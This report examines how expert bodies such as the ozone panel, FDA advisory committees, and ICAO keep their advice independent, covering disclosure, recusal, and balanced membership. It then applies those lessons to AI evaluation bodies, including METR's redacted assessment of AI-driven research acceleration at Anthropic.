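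Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, gives the standard explanation in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). Before 1987, governments had struggled to find out whether substitutes for CFCs were feasible, because the companies that knew had no reason to tell them. The treaty led companies to expect to lose CFCs, so they needed to know what else would work. The committees were a good place to find out, because an engineer who shared one solution could learn several from other firms.

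The mix of members also made it hard for a supplier to claim that CFCs had no alternative, because the solvents committee included engineers from firms that were replacing them. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113, partly because US military specifications favoured it. AT&T helped to develop an alternative made from plant oils, and the Canadian company Nortel stopped using CFC-113 by early 1992, in part by changing its soldering so that boards no longer needed cleaning. Users had no loyalty to CFCs, which were only one input among many. Even the chemical producers stood to gain, since DuPont and others could sell more expensive substitutes.

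Parson also stresses how narrow the questions were. The committees judged whether a substitute would work for a given use, and by when, while governments decided what to ban. Engineers could therefore answer honestly without committing their employers to a policy, and their colleagues could more easily spot an answer that was really about policy.

### Doubts about the ozone panel

Rival companies can all overlook the same thing. The panel was much better at judging whether CFCs could be eliminated than at judging whose product should replace them. Many of the substitutes that chemical producers favoured were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but can warm the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 1992 Greenpeace and a small East German manufacturer showed that a refrigerator could run on propane and butane, cheap gases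 that nobody could patent. Greenpeace complained that industry experts had been too quick to dismiss these gases as flammable. Hydrocarbon refrigerators spread through Europe within a few years, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to phase down HFCs.

The arrangement worked less well for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to sterilize soil. Developed countries had to give it up by 2005 except for "critical" uses, and a committee of the panel assessed each request. The United States obtained an exemption that year for more than a third of its original consumption, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), the sociologist Brian Gareau argued that the treaty had come to protect American growers' market position. Governments made the final decisions, so the panel was not solely responsible, but the committee's experts disagreed far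 more than the solvents engineers had.

The panel's rules on conflicts of interest came after its greatest successes. Governments adopted a code of conduct in 1996 and more detailed guidelines in 2012. Members must disclose business and financial interests every year, including any company funding for their participation, and the treaty's secretariat publishes the disclosures. A member with a conflict may have to stand aside from part of the work, but working in the industry does not by itself disqualify anyone. The rules probably help public trust, but they cannot explain why the panel gave useful advice in 1989.

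### What separated the two cases

Governments took the final decision in both cases, so leaving the decision to them cannot have been enough. Other differences look more important:

| Condition | Aircraft standard | Ozone panel | Can founders design it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in the room gains from a strict finding | Rarely | Often | Partly |
| Who speaks for industry | Mainly trade associations | Engineers from individual firms | Yes |
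| Question for the experts | Which limit to set | Whether a substitute works, and by when | Yes |
| Binding limit before the experts start | No | Yes | Yes, if governments agree |
| Who can check a company's claim | Few people outside the company | Other users, in their own factories | Partly |
| Access to the results | Confidential papers | Free public reports, though closed meetings | Yes |

Aircraft manufacturers were rivals too, but Airbus and Boeing both benefited from a loose limit, and a trade association has to take a position that all its members can accept. ICSA pointed out that newer aircraft from Bombardier and from Chinese and Russian manufacturers could easily have met the in-production limit in 2023. Those companies might have gained from an earlier cut-off that removed older competing aircraft. The panel would have been more likely to hear this if their engineers had sat on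 it separately from the trade association.

Governments can also choose whether to set a limit before or after they seek the industry's advice. The ozone experts advised on how to meet and tighten an existing limit, so a company that stayed silent risked a ban it was not ready for. The manufacturers advising ICAO were helping to decide whether a limit would affect them at all, so they lost nothing by being silent or pessimistic. Governments could have reversed this incentive by first setting a modest limit that would tighten automatically unless the committee showed that the tighter limit was unworkable.

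Two cases cannot show which condition mattered most, and CFCs may have been easier to replace than jet engines are to improve. Methyl bromide is a closer comparison to CFCs because the same treaty and panel covered both. Fewer methyl bromide users stood to gain from a substitute, and the panel's advice became more contentious. This suggests that rival interests mattered more than procedures. That is a problem for the founders of a new body, who can choose the panel's members but cannot create a company that profits from strict recommendations. Where no such company exists, they would need to pay for equally skilled experts who do not work for the industry and give them access to the same data.

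## Which safeguards kept industry at a distance

Most organizations cannot fill a panel with skilled people without industry ties, so they admit some experts who have them and try to limit the effect of those ties. They can require disclosure, remove people from decisions, impose waiting periods between jobs, balance the membership, publish the record, consult a second panel or laboratory, or let only their own staff sign the conclusion. The organizations described so far have rarely measured whether these safeguards change decisions. Most measurements come from medicine, especially the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs.

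### How much company ties change advice

Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020) reviewed 21 studies that compared documents by authors with and without conflicts of interest. The results for financial ties are risk ratios, so a ratio of 1.20 means favourable recommendations were 20 percent more common where there were ties.

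| Type of document | Documents compared | Risk ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |

Each range includes 1, which would mean no difference, so none of the four results is convincing alone. Together they give a ratio of 1.26, with a range of 1.09 to 1.44, but the reviewers had not planned that combined analysis. Fifteen of the studies compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as the drug they covered. The difference may also arise because companies hire experts who already like their products.

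Votes on FDA committees are a cleaner test, because members with and without ties judge the same drug at the same meeting. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes from 1997 to 2011. Compared with members without ties, those whose only ties were to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour. Those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If a member without ties had a 60 percent chance of voting yes, the first ratio would raise it to about 69 percent and the second to about 88 percent. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear tendency either way.

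Two other studies examined whether such votes changed the outcome. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) covered 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. Someone declared a conflict at 73 percent of them. Among the meetings whose votes could be analysed, removing every member with a conflict would have made the tally less favourable to the drug at 31 and more favourable at 8, but would not have reversed any result. *FDA Advisory Committees* (Searle Civil Justice Institute, 2013) covered 5,719 votes on 416 drugs. Experts with conflicts voted for approval 64.2 percent of the time and other experts 62.6 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing all members with conflicts would have changed five results, in no consistent direction.

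The first of these studies came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure. The Searle institute's board included lawyers from the drug companies Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. Public Citizen and the institute had opposite sympathies, so their agreement that ties to industry rarely decided a vote is fairly persuasive.

Financial ties can still matter greatly at a single meeting. In 2005 a committee considered the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. According to Lurie and colleagues, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, against 56 percent for members without conflicts. Without the votes of members with conflicts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

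### Three loyal votes on a panel of twelve

A simple model shows why a few votes can be harmless at most meetings and decisive at a close one. Suppose that nine members vote independently and each has a 0.4 chance of voting yes. The panel approves a product if at least five do, and the probability is

Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9,k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(9−k) ≈ 0.27

If three members who always vote yes join the nine, a majority is seven of twelve. Only four of the original nine then need to agree, and the chance of approval rises to 52 percent. With three ordinary members instead, it would be 16 percent.

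| Panel and rule | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Nine ordinary members, majority | 27% |
| Nine ordinary and three loyal members, majority | 52% |
| Twelve ordinary members, majority | 16% |
| Three loyal members recused, majority of those present | 27% |
| Three loyal members recused, seven votes still required | 2.5% |
| Three loyal members and three firm opponents added, majority | 27% |
| Everyone must agree, with or without the loyal members | 0.03% |

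Disclosing the three members' industry ties leaves the chance of approval at 52 percent unless the official who receives the panel's advice discounts their votes. That official could read a vote of seven to five as four to five among the members without ties. But if the three respond to disclosure by arguing harder, and raise every other member's chance of voting yes to 45 percent, the panel approves 64 percent of the time.

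Recusal, in which a member stands aside from a decision, returns the chance to 27 percent if the rules count only the members present. If the three members may speak before they leave, and still influence their colleagues as much, the chance is 38 percent.

Under a consensus rule, the votes of the three members loyal to industry do not help win approval, because the other nine must all agree anyway. But any one of the three can block a restriction on a product already on sale. Consensus therefore protects whatever outcome follows when the panel fails to agree. Real panels also talk until they reach a compromise, so the figure of 0.03 percent is far too low for them.

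### Disclosure

Disclosure is meant to let people discount advice from someone with an interest in it, but people can evade it by leaving interests out. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2019 review in which 32 percent of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. People also tend to disclose only what a rule demands. From 2002 the FDA required more detail about members' interests but not the names of competing companies. The required details soon appeared in almost every disclosure, while the share that named the competitor fell from 54 to 1 percent. The rate of declared conflicts hardly changed.

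Even honest disclosure can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation on experiments run with George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes a test with 147 students. Some guessed the value of coins in six jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance, and they earned more for accurate guesses. Others examined the jars closely and gave advice. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but the rest earned more when it was too high, and only some of the guessers were told this.

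The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. The guessers trusted the advice somewhat less after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their average error grew from $5.14 to $6.69. In a second experiment, 261 people estimated or advised on the prices of houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it.

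In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two reasons why advisers might exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel free to mislead someone who has been warned. A direct replication has since found the same effect on advisers, but the harm to the people they advised was less clear.

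Professionals may behave better than students playing a role. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure typically made the advice of real doctors and financial advisers less biased, perhaps because it reminded them that clients come first. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) replies that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. An expert who sincerely believes in a sponsor's product shows no sign of lying.

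Both sides mostly studied advisers who knew more than the people they advised. An ethics office that receives a declaration of interests can discount the expert's advice, but it can also keep the expert out of the decision, which is probably the best use of disclosure.

### Recusal, exclusion and their cost

Exclusion goes further than recusal because it keeps a person off the panel altogether. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), FDA committee members list their interests on a confidential form before each meeting. If staff find a financial conflict, they must either recuse the member or obtain a waiver that lets the member take part. A waiver is allowed if the interest is too small to matter or if the committee's need for the member's skill outweighs the conflict.

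The FDA's two committees on opioids sent 496 invitations to 17 meetings between 2018 and 2025. These led to 15 recusals and one waiver, for a member who held between $25,000 and $50,000 in shares of two competing firms. Such low numbers could mean the FDA invites few people with conflicts or judges conflicts leniently. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the agency withdrew its ten-step explanation of these decisions in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026.

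A recused expert can also speak at the public hearing of the same meeting. Lurie and colleagues found one committee member who did this after being recused for inventing a competing product, though he disclosed his interest. Companies paid for speakers to travel to these hearings 47 times in four years. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether conflicts changed members' votes. However, public speakers with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The FDA encourages public speakers to disclose their interests but does not require it.

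Excluding experts with conflicts of interest can leave a committee without expertise it needs. FDA staff and former committee members told GAO in an earlier review that industry wanted the same experts for its research. One committee considered the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

In 2007 Congress limited the number of waivers the FDA could grant. Cooper and a co-author (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members' average expertise then fell sharply and that committees voted for approval more often, presumably the opposite of what Congress wanted. Cooper had also worked on the Searle report. This kind of comparison cannot fully separate the law's effects from those of other changes in the same years, such as better drugs. Congress removed the limit in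 2012.

When a committee excludes experts with industry ties, the loss of skill could easily outweigh the gain in independence. Suppose a committee has nine members, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 90 percent of the time. If exclusion leaves members who are each right only 60 percent of the time, the figure falls to 73 percent.

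But organizations also exaggerate the shortage of experts without conflicts. Seven of the 16 committees Lurie and colleagues studied kept their conflict rates at or below 20 percent. GAO thought the FDA, which relied heavily on word of mouth, might have found more suitable people if it had searched more widely. When a search finds no suitable expert without a conflict, the panel can still question a specialist who has one and then decide without them, as the WHO's cancer agency did on glyphosate.

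### Waiting periods

A waiting period before an appointment gives old loyalties time to fade, and one afterwards makes it harder for a company to reward a helpful decision with a job. Organizations differ in how far back they check. The FDA form that Lurie and colleagues describe covered consulting in the previous 12 months, while the WHO asks about the previous four years. Neither check covers paid work that begins after the meeting, as it did for one adviser to the glyphosate panel.

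A company can get around a waiting period by informally agreeing with an expert on a job that starts the day the period ends. Shares are a bigger problem because they give the expert a financial interest in the company for as long as the expert holds them, so a waiting period also needs a rule on selling them.

Waiting periods have the weakest measured support of these safeguards. The FDA studies relied on members' required declarations, which included little about ties that had ended years before, so the studies cannot show how quickly a former employee's bias fades. A long wait is also expensive for an expert in a field with few employers, and an organization may have to pay experts during the wait to get them to apply.

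### Balanced membership

In the voting model, three firm opponents exactly cancel out three loyal members. This works only if such opponents exist and know as much as the loyal members. Both conditions held on the ozone panel, but mostly not on ICAO's emissions committee.

The FDA evidence gives balance some support, since members with ties to several competing companies showed no clear lean towards any applicant. But each of those votes was about one company's product, so they could not show whether members favoured the industry as a whole. A member paid by every firm in an industry may be neutral between them and still oppose a rule that would cost them all money.

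Organizations also break their own rules on committee balance. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* found 41 organizations that said most members of a guideline committee must be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued a guideline for which most committee members declared financial ties to companies. Some of those ties may have been too small or remote to count as conflicts, but probably not all.

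Members who represent the public can also have ties to industry. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* cites estimates that 68 percent of patient advocacy organizations take money from drug, device and biotechnology companies, and that 12 percent get more than half of their income from industry. A patient who represents such a group may have nothing to declare personally. An organization that wants public members to counterbalance industry therefore has to ask who funds the group as well as who pays the representative.

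### Published records

Researchers could count votes and conflicts of interest at the FDA because it publishes transcripts. ICAO's emissions papers are confidential, so outsiders cannot do the same there. Publication also discourages members from making claims that specialists elsewhere would recognize as false.

A published record does not stop a bad decision by itself, as the IPCC's glacier error showed. Members can also settle matters in private and put only a formal exchange on the record. Publication works best when the rules require an answer to each serious objection and someone outside has the skill and time to read the record.

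### Second panels and laboratories

Only a good second opinion can expose bias in the first. *Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) reports four experiments in which advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew that a second opinion was available. They seem to have felt less responsible for the person they were advising. The bias grew when they knew the second opinion was poor, and shrank when it was expert and easy to get.

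A weak second panel may therefore be worse than none. The second panel needs the same access to evidence as the first and has to answer the same question, whereas the WHO's two panels on glyphosate answered different ones. Laboratories can meet these conditions more easily than committees, because two laboratories can measure the same sample and blind controls can test both.

### Staff who sign the conclusion

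The IAEA takes measurements from outside laboratories but draws its own conclusions about states. A companion review by Cochrane gives some support for this division of work. Systematic reviews whose authors had financial conflicts were about twice as likely to have conclusions favourable to a treatment (a risk ratio of 1.98, with a range of 1.26 to 3.11). Two studies found no evidence that the reviews' underlying results differed. Although two studies are limited evidence, they suggest that financial conflicts affect how results are interpreted more than the results themselves.

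The separation is only a formality if the staff lack the skill to question what they sign. They can also ignore their outside experts or stop consulting them. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA usually followed its committees between 2010 and 2021, but consulted fewer of them over time. When the two disagreed, the agency was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. Its staff may have had good reasons, so this does not prove that industry had captured the FDA. But a staff signature offers no protection if industry has more influence over the staff than over the panel.

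### How far the medical evidence carries over

The direction of the effect probably carries over to other fields better than its size does. The FDA recused the members with the largest conflicts before they could vote, so the studies may understate what would happen without screening. Most of the experts who voted also worked outside the companies and received only part of their income from them, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose whole salary comes from a manufacturer.

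Drug trials give committee members shared evidence to debate. When the evidence is thinner, or only the company has it, members must rely more on judgement, and their biases can affect the decision more. A company can then influence the outcome through the data it supplies, as aircraft manufacturers could at ICAO, and restricting who votes would not prevent this.

The medical studies also provide little evidence about independence from governments, because they measured fees and shares. For an official lent by a government, the strongest tie may be the prospect of promotion at home, which no disclosure form records. The evidence on independence from governments consists of individual cases such as UNSCOM.

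### The arrangements compared

The first table applies the five questions from the start of the report to the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the expert? | Who pays? | Who sets the question? | Who can check the answer? | Who signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA cost-free experts | Lender shortlists, IAEA picks | Lending government | IAEA | IAEA staff, if they have the skill | IAEA |
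| UNSCOM inspectors | Governments | Governments | Security Council | Few people outside weapons programmes | UNSCOM |
| UNMOVIC inspectors | UN | UN, from Iraqi oil money | Security Council | Few people outside weapons programmes | UNMOVIC's chairman |
| ICAO safety auditors | Home authority nominates, ICAO approves | Mainly the home authority | ICAO | ICAO headquarters | ICAO |
| Member-state laboratories | The organization approves them | Mainly the host state | The organization | Other laboratories | The organization |
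| WHO influenza network | WHO designates the centres | Host institutions, plus a fixed industry fee | WHO | Everyone, after the next flu season | WHO, on the experts' advice |
| IPCC authors | Elected scientists, mostly from nominations | Employers | Governments, through the outline | Anyone who can read the studies | Authors, with governments approving the summary |
| WHO expert committees | WHO | Employers, with WHO covering travel | WHO | Outsiders, if the data are public | The committee, then WHO |
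| ICAO emissions committee | States and observer organizations | States and employers | ICAO | Few people outside the manufacturers | ICAO's Council |
| Ozone technology panel | Governments and co-chairs | Employers, governments or a treaty fund | Governments | Rival firms and users | The panel, with governments setting limits |

The second table gives a verdict on each, with the strength of the evidence in brackets.

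| Arrangement | Independent of industry? | Independent of governments? | Main basis for the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA cost-free experts | Mostly (weak) | Partly (weak) | The rules, with no known case of a skewed finding |
| UNSCOM inspectors | Not tested | No (fairly strong) | Detailed press reports of spying |
| UNMOVIC inspectors | Not tested | Mostly (weak) | No similar scandal, but less than four months of inspections |
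| ICAO safety auditors | Mostly (weak) | Partly (weak) | Standard questions and central review, but no measure of leniency |
| Member-state laboratories | Yes (moderate) | Mostly (moderate) | Impartial grading at the OPCW, though a single false result is hard to catch |
| WHO influenza network | Mostly (moderate) | Partly (moderate) | A fixed fee that companies cannot vary, and recovery from the US withdrawal |
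| IPCC authors | Mostly (moderate) | Chapters mostly, summary partly (moderate) | Public drafts and comments, and studies of how the text changed |
| WHO expert committees | Partly (moderate) | Mostly (weak) | Better procedures since 2007, but repeated disputes over company ties |
| ICAO emissions committee | No (fairly strong) | No (moderate) | A limit that both its critics and the US government expected to cut nothing |
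| Ozone technology panel | Mostly on CFCs, less on methyl bromide (moderate) | Partly (weak) | A fast end to CFCs, then contested exemptions for farmers |

Access to evidence fits these verdicts on industry better than payment does. Employers supported many members of both the ozone panel and ICAO's emissions committee, yet the two bodies gave very different advice. Companies had the most influence where few outsiders could test their claims. This pattern is suggestive at best, because it comes from only ten arrangements. It also does not hold for governments, which could place spies in UNSCOM no matter how well anyone checked the inspectors' findings.

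## How AI bodies obtain expertise today

Outsiders find it even harder to check an AI company's claims than an aircraft manufacturer's. AI companies can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside knows it exists. They also hold the records of its training and test results, and most of the specialists who could interpret those records work for the same few companies.

Findings about AI also go out of date faster. A good study of a glacier stays useful for years, but a test of an AI model covers one version, which the developer may replace within months. The IPCC took almost three years to produce its report on 1.5°C of warming, and an AI report on that schedule would describe models that hardly anyone still used by the time it came out.

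Since 2023, governments have set up two international panels to review published research and several offices to test models. Companies have also begun to give access to private evaluators, whom they choose themselves.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it and works with a team of writers. The first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 contributing experts, and the second, in February 2026, had more than 100.

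For the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, as do reviewers from AI companies and civil society groups. The writers decide what to change, so no government can hold up a sentence, as it could at an IPCC approval session. Governments give up that power but do not commit themselves to anything. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, which was published anyway.

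The report's secretariat is housed in Britain's AI Security Institute, so one government pays for the office that organizes the work. The institute also tests models, and its results are part of the evidence the writers assess. If the writers thought one of these tests was poor, they would have to criticize their own host. There is no sign that this has softened any passage, but housing the secretariat elsewhere would avoid the problem.

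The first edition of the International AI Safety Report was out of date before it appeared. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note to warn readers. The team has since published short updates between editions, in October and November 2025, which seems sensible in a field that moves this fast.

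Even when they work quickly, the writers rely on published material, and much of what is published about the newest models comes from the developers. A reviewer from a company can correct a mistake about the company's own model, but the writers often cannot check the correction.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Anyone could apply, and more than 2,600 people did. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 to three-year terms. Members serve in a personal capacity.

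No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Members must disclose interests that could conflict with their role. These rules limit any one company's influence but do not bar people with company ties. Most members are academics, but Wang Jian, one of the two from China, founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business.

The nationality rule limits the United States to 5 percent of the seats, although it probably has more leading AI specialists than any other country. Both American members are university professors. The rule makes the panel easier for other countries to trust, but it leaves few members with recent inside knowledge of frontier models.

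The General Assembly approved the list of appointees to the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence. The American vote could not block the appointments, but the panel cannot demand evidence from companies, and the United States, which has the most power over the leading companies, opposed the panel's creation.

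The panel must give the UN an annual summary report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The first was due at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026, about five months after the panel's members were appointed. The IPCC's review periods alone normally take that long, so a new panel on this schedule can do little more than summarize existing summaries.

The UN panel will also depend on some of the same people as the Safety Report. Bengio chairs the report, is a member of the panel, and helped lead the drafting of an EU code of practice for AI developers. He is an obvious choice for each job, but if all three bodies reach the same view, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

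### Government institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and a mandate to recruit from the industry. It has advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, made up of civil-service pay and a special allowance. The top salary, about $190,000, is more than the IAEA's starting pay for a senior inspector but only slightly more than half the lowest salary Anthropic advertised for safety researchers, not counting any shares.

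The institute has nevertheless attracted people from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who became its chair, agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build large AI models, which is a better safeguard than only disclosing them.

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. Paul Christiano, its first head of AI safety, had worked at OpenAI. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tested. Nothing suggests that she favoured the company, but staff at such institutes can see that the companies they test might later offer them good jobs.

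Governments choose the staff of their AI institutes and decide what they examine, so a minister can redirect the work without replacing any of the experts. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and national security. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

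Companies decide what the experts can see. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their public release. The tests were real checks, because the institutes used their own methods and could compare the two companies' models. But each institute had limited time with the models and no legal right to them, so a company that disliked the findings could have offered less access next time.

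### The network's joint tests

In 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include Kenya, Singapore, the United States and Britain, but not China. The network has no laboratory or inspectors of its own, so it depends on what each member can do and is willing to share.

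The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint exercise in November 2024, testing Meta's Llama 3.1. A second exercise, led by Singapore, tested models from Mistral and Google in ten languages. The institutes found that small differences in method, such as how a tester words the instructions, could noticeably change the results. Two countries could therefore disagree about whether a model is dangerous because they tested it differently.

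All these models had downloadable weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so any institute could run its own copy. The exercises were closer to the chemical weapons laboratories' proficiency tests than to an inspection, because they showed whether institutes could agree about a model that everyone could examine. Companies usually keep their strongest models on their own servers, and an institute with private access to one often cannot share that access with its partners.

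### The EU AI Office

The European Union has legal powers that the others lack. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and access the model to evaluate it. Since August 2026 it can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office does the technical work.

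The European Commission's AI Office can make little use of its right of access without people who know what to ask for. It hires its own specialists and, like other Commission departments, takes seconded national experts. These experts seem mostly to act for the Commission while they are there, although several of their governments would like to protect a national AI developer, even if they would rarely own one. The office has also offered outside firms contracts worth about €9 million to help assess severe risks.

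Under the AI Act, the Commission also selects a scientific panel of up to 60 experts. They can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint them to carry out evaluations. They must be independent of every AI developer, a stricter requirement than the UN panel's. The Commission planned to choose about 80 percent of them from the EU and a few neighbouring countries, although most frontier developers are American or Chinese.

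In practice, evaluators chosen by the developers will still do much of the testing. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models, but they may go without if they search and find nobody suitable. The Commission can check whether the search was serious, but this will be hard to judge while there are so few evaluators.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

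The best-documented case of an outside evaluator working inside an AI company is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR is a Berkeley non-profit, founded by a former OpenAI employee, that tests frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in its offices.

Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

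But Anthropic decides who meets its criteria. Its other evaluators include Accenture, a consultancy that also sells services built on Anthropic's Claude models. Those services are a small part of Accenture's business, so they may not make it very dependent on Anthropic. Still, an outside body would at least have asked whether they did before appointing Accenture.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, about 27 person-weeks in total. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

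The team wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because an AI system that helps build a better successor could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the figures Bot Mutiny reported.

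| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's combined index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. An outsider would need the underlying data to tell which explanation is right.

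Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

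That reason is plausible, and keeping such methods secret may even serve the public interest. But the same information is commercially valuable, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so a second evaluator with the same access might have reached a different result.

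ICAO also withholds the evidence behind its safety audits, but its headquarters reviews an auditor's findings before issuing them. Nobody outside Anthropic had both the access and the duty to check METR's findings.

The arrangement still produced information that the company had not volunteered. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version that METR read was less definite. In it, the company gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

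This difference mattered because a doubling was the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The timing suggests that the review had some influence, though the company may have been about to disclose this anyway.

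METR had also criticized Anthropic before getting this level of access. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic still invited METR in, which is some evidence that criticism does not end the relationship. But this is only one company in one year, and Anthropic also decides whether to invite METR again.

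### The Paris declaration

Four days after METR's assessment appeared, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris on AI safety. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google, Meta and SpaceX did not sign.

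The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also agree to support tests by qualified independent evaluators, but only where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and fits "existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic could sign this without giving up its right to redact. The declaration does not settle who chooses the evaluators or who pays them.

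It is more specific about sharing results. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and risk assessments. They also say the institutes' network could help make results easier to compare. If they do this, an institute in a country without its own access to a model could at least see how others tested it. But each signatory can decide what counts as sensitive, and METR's experience shows that this can cover a lot.

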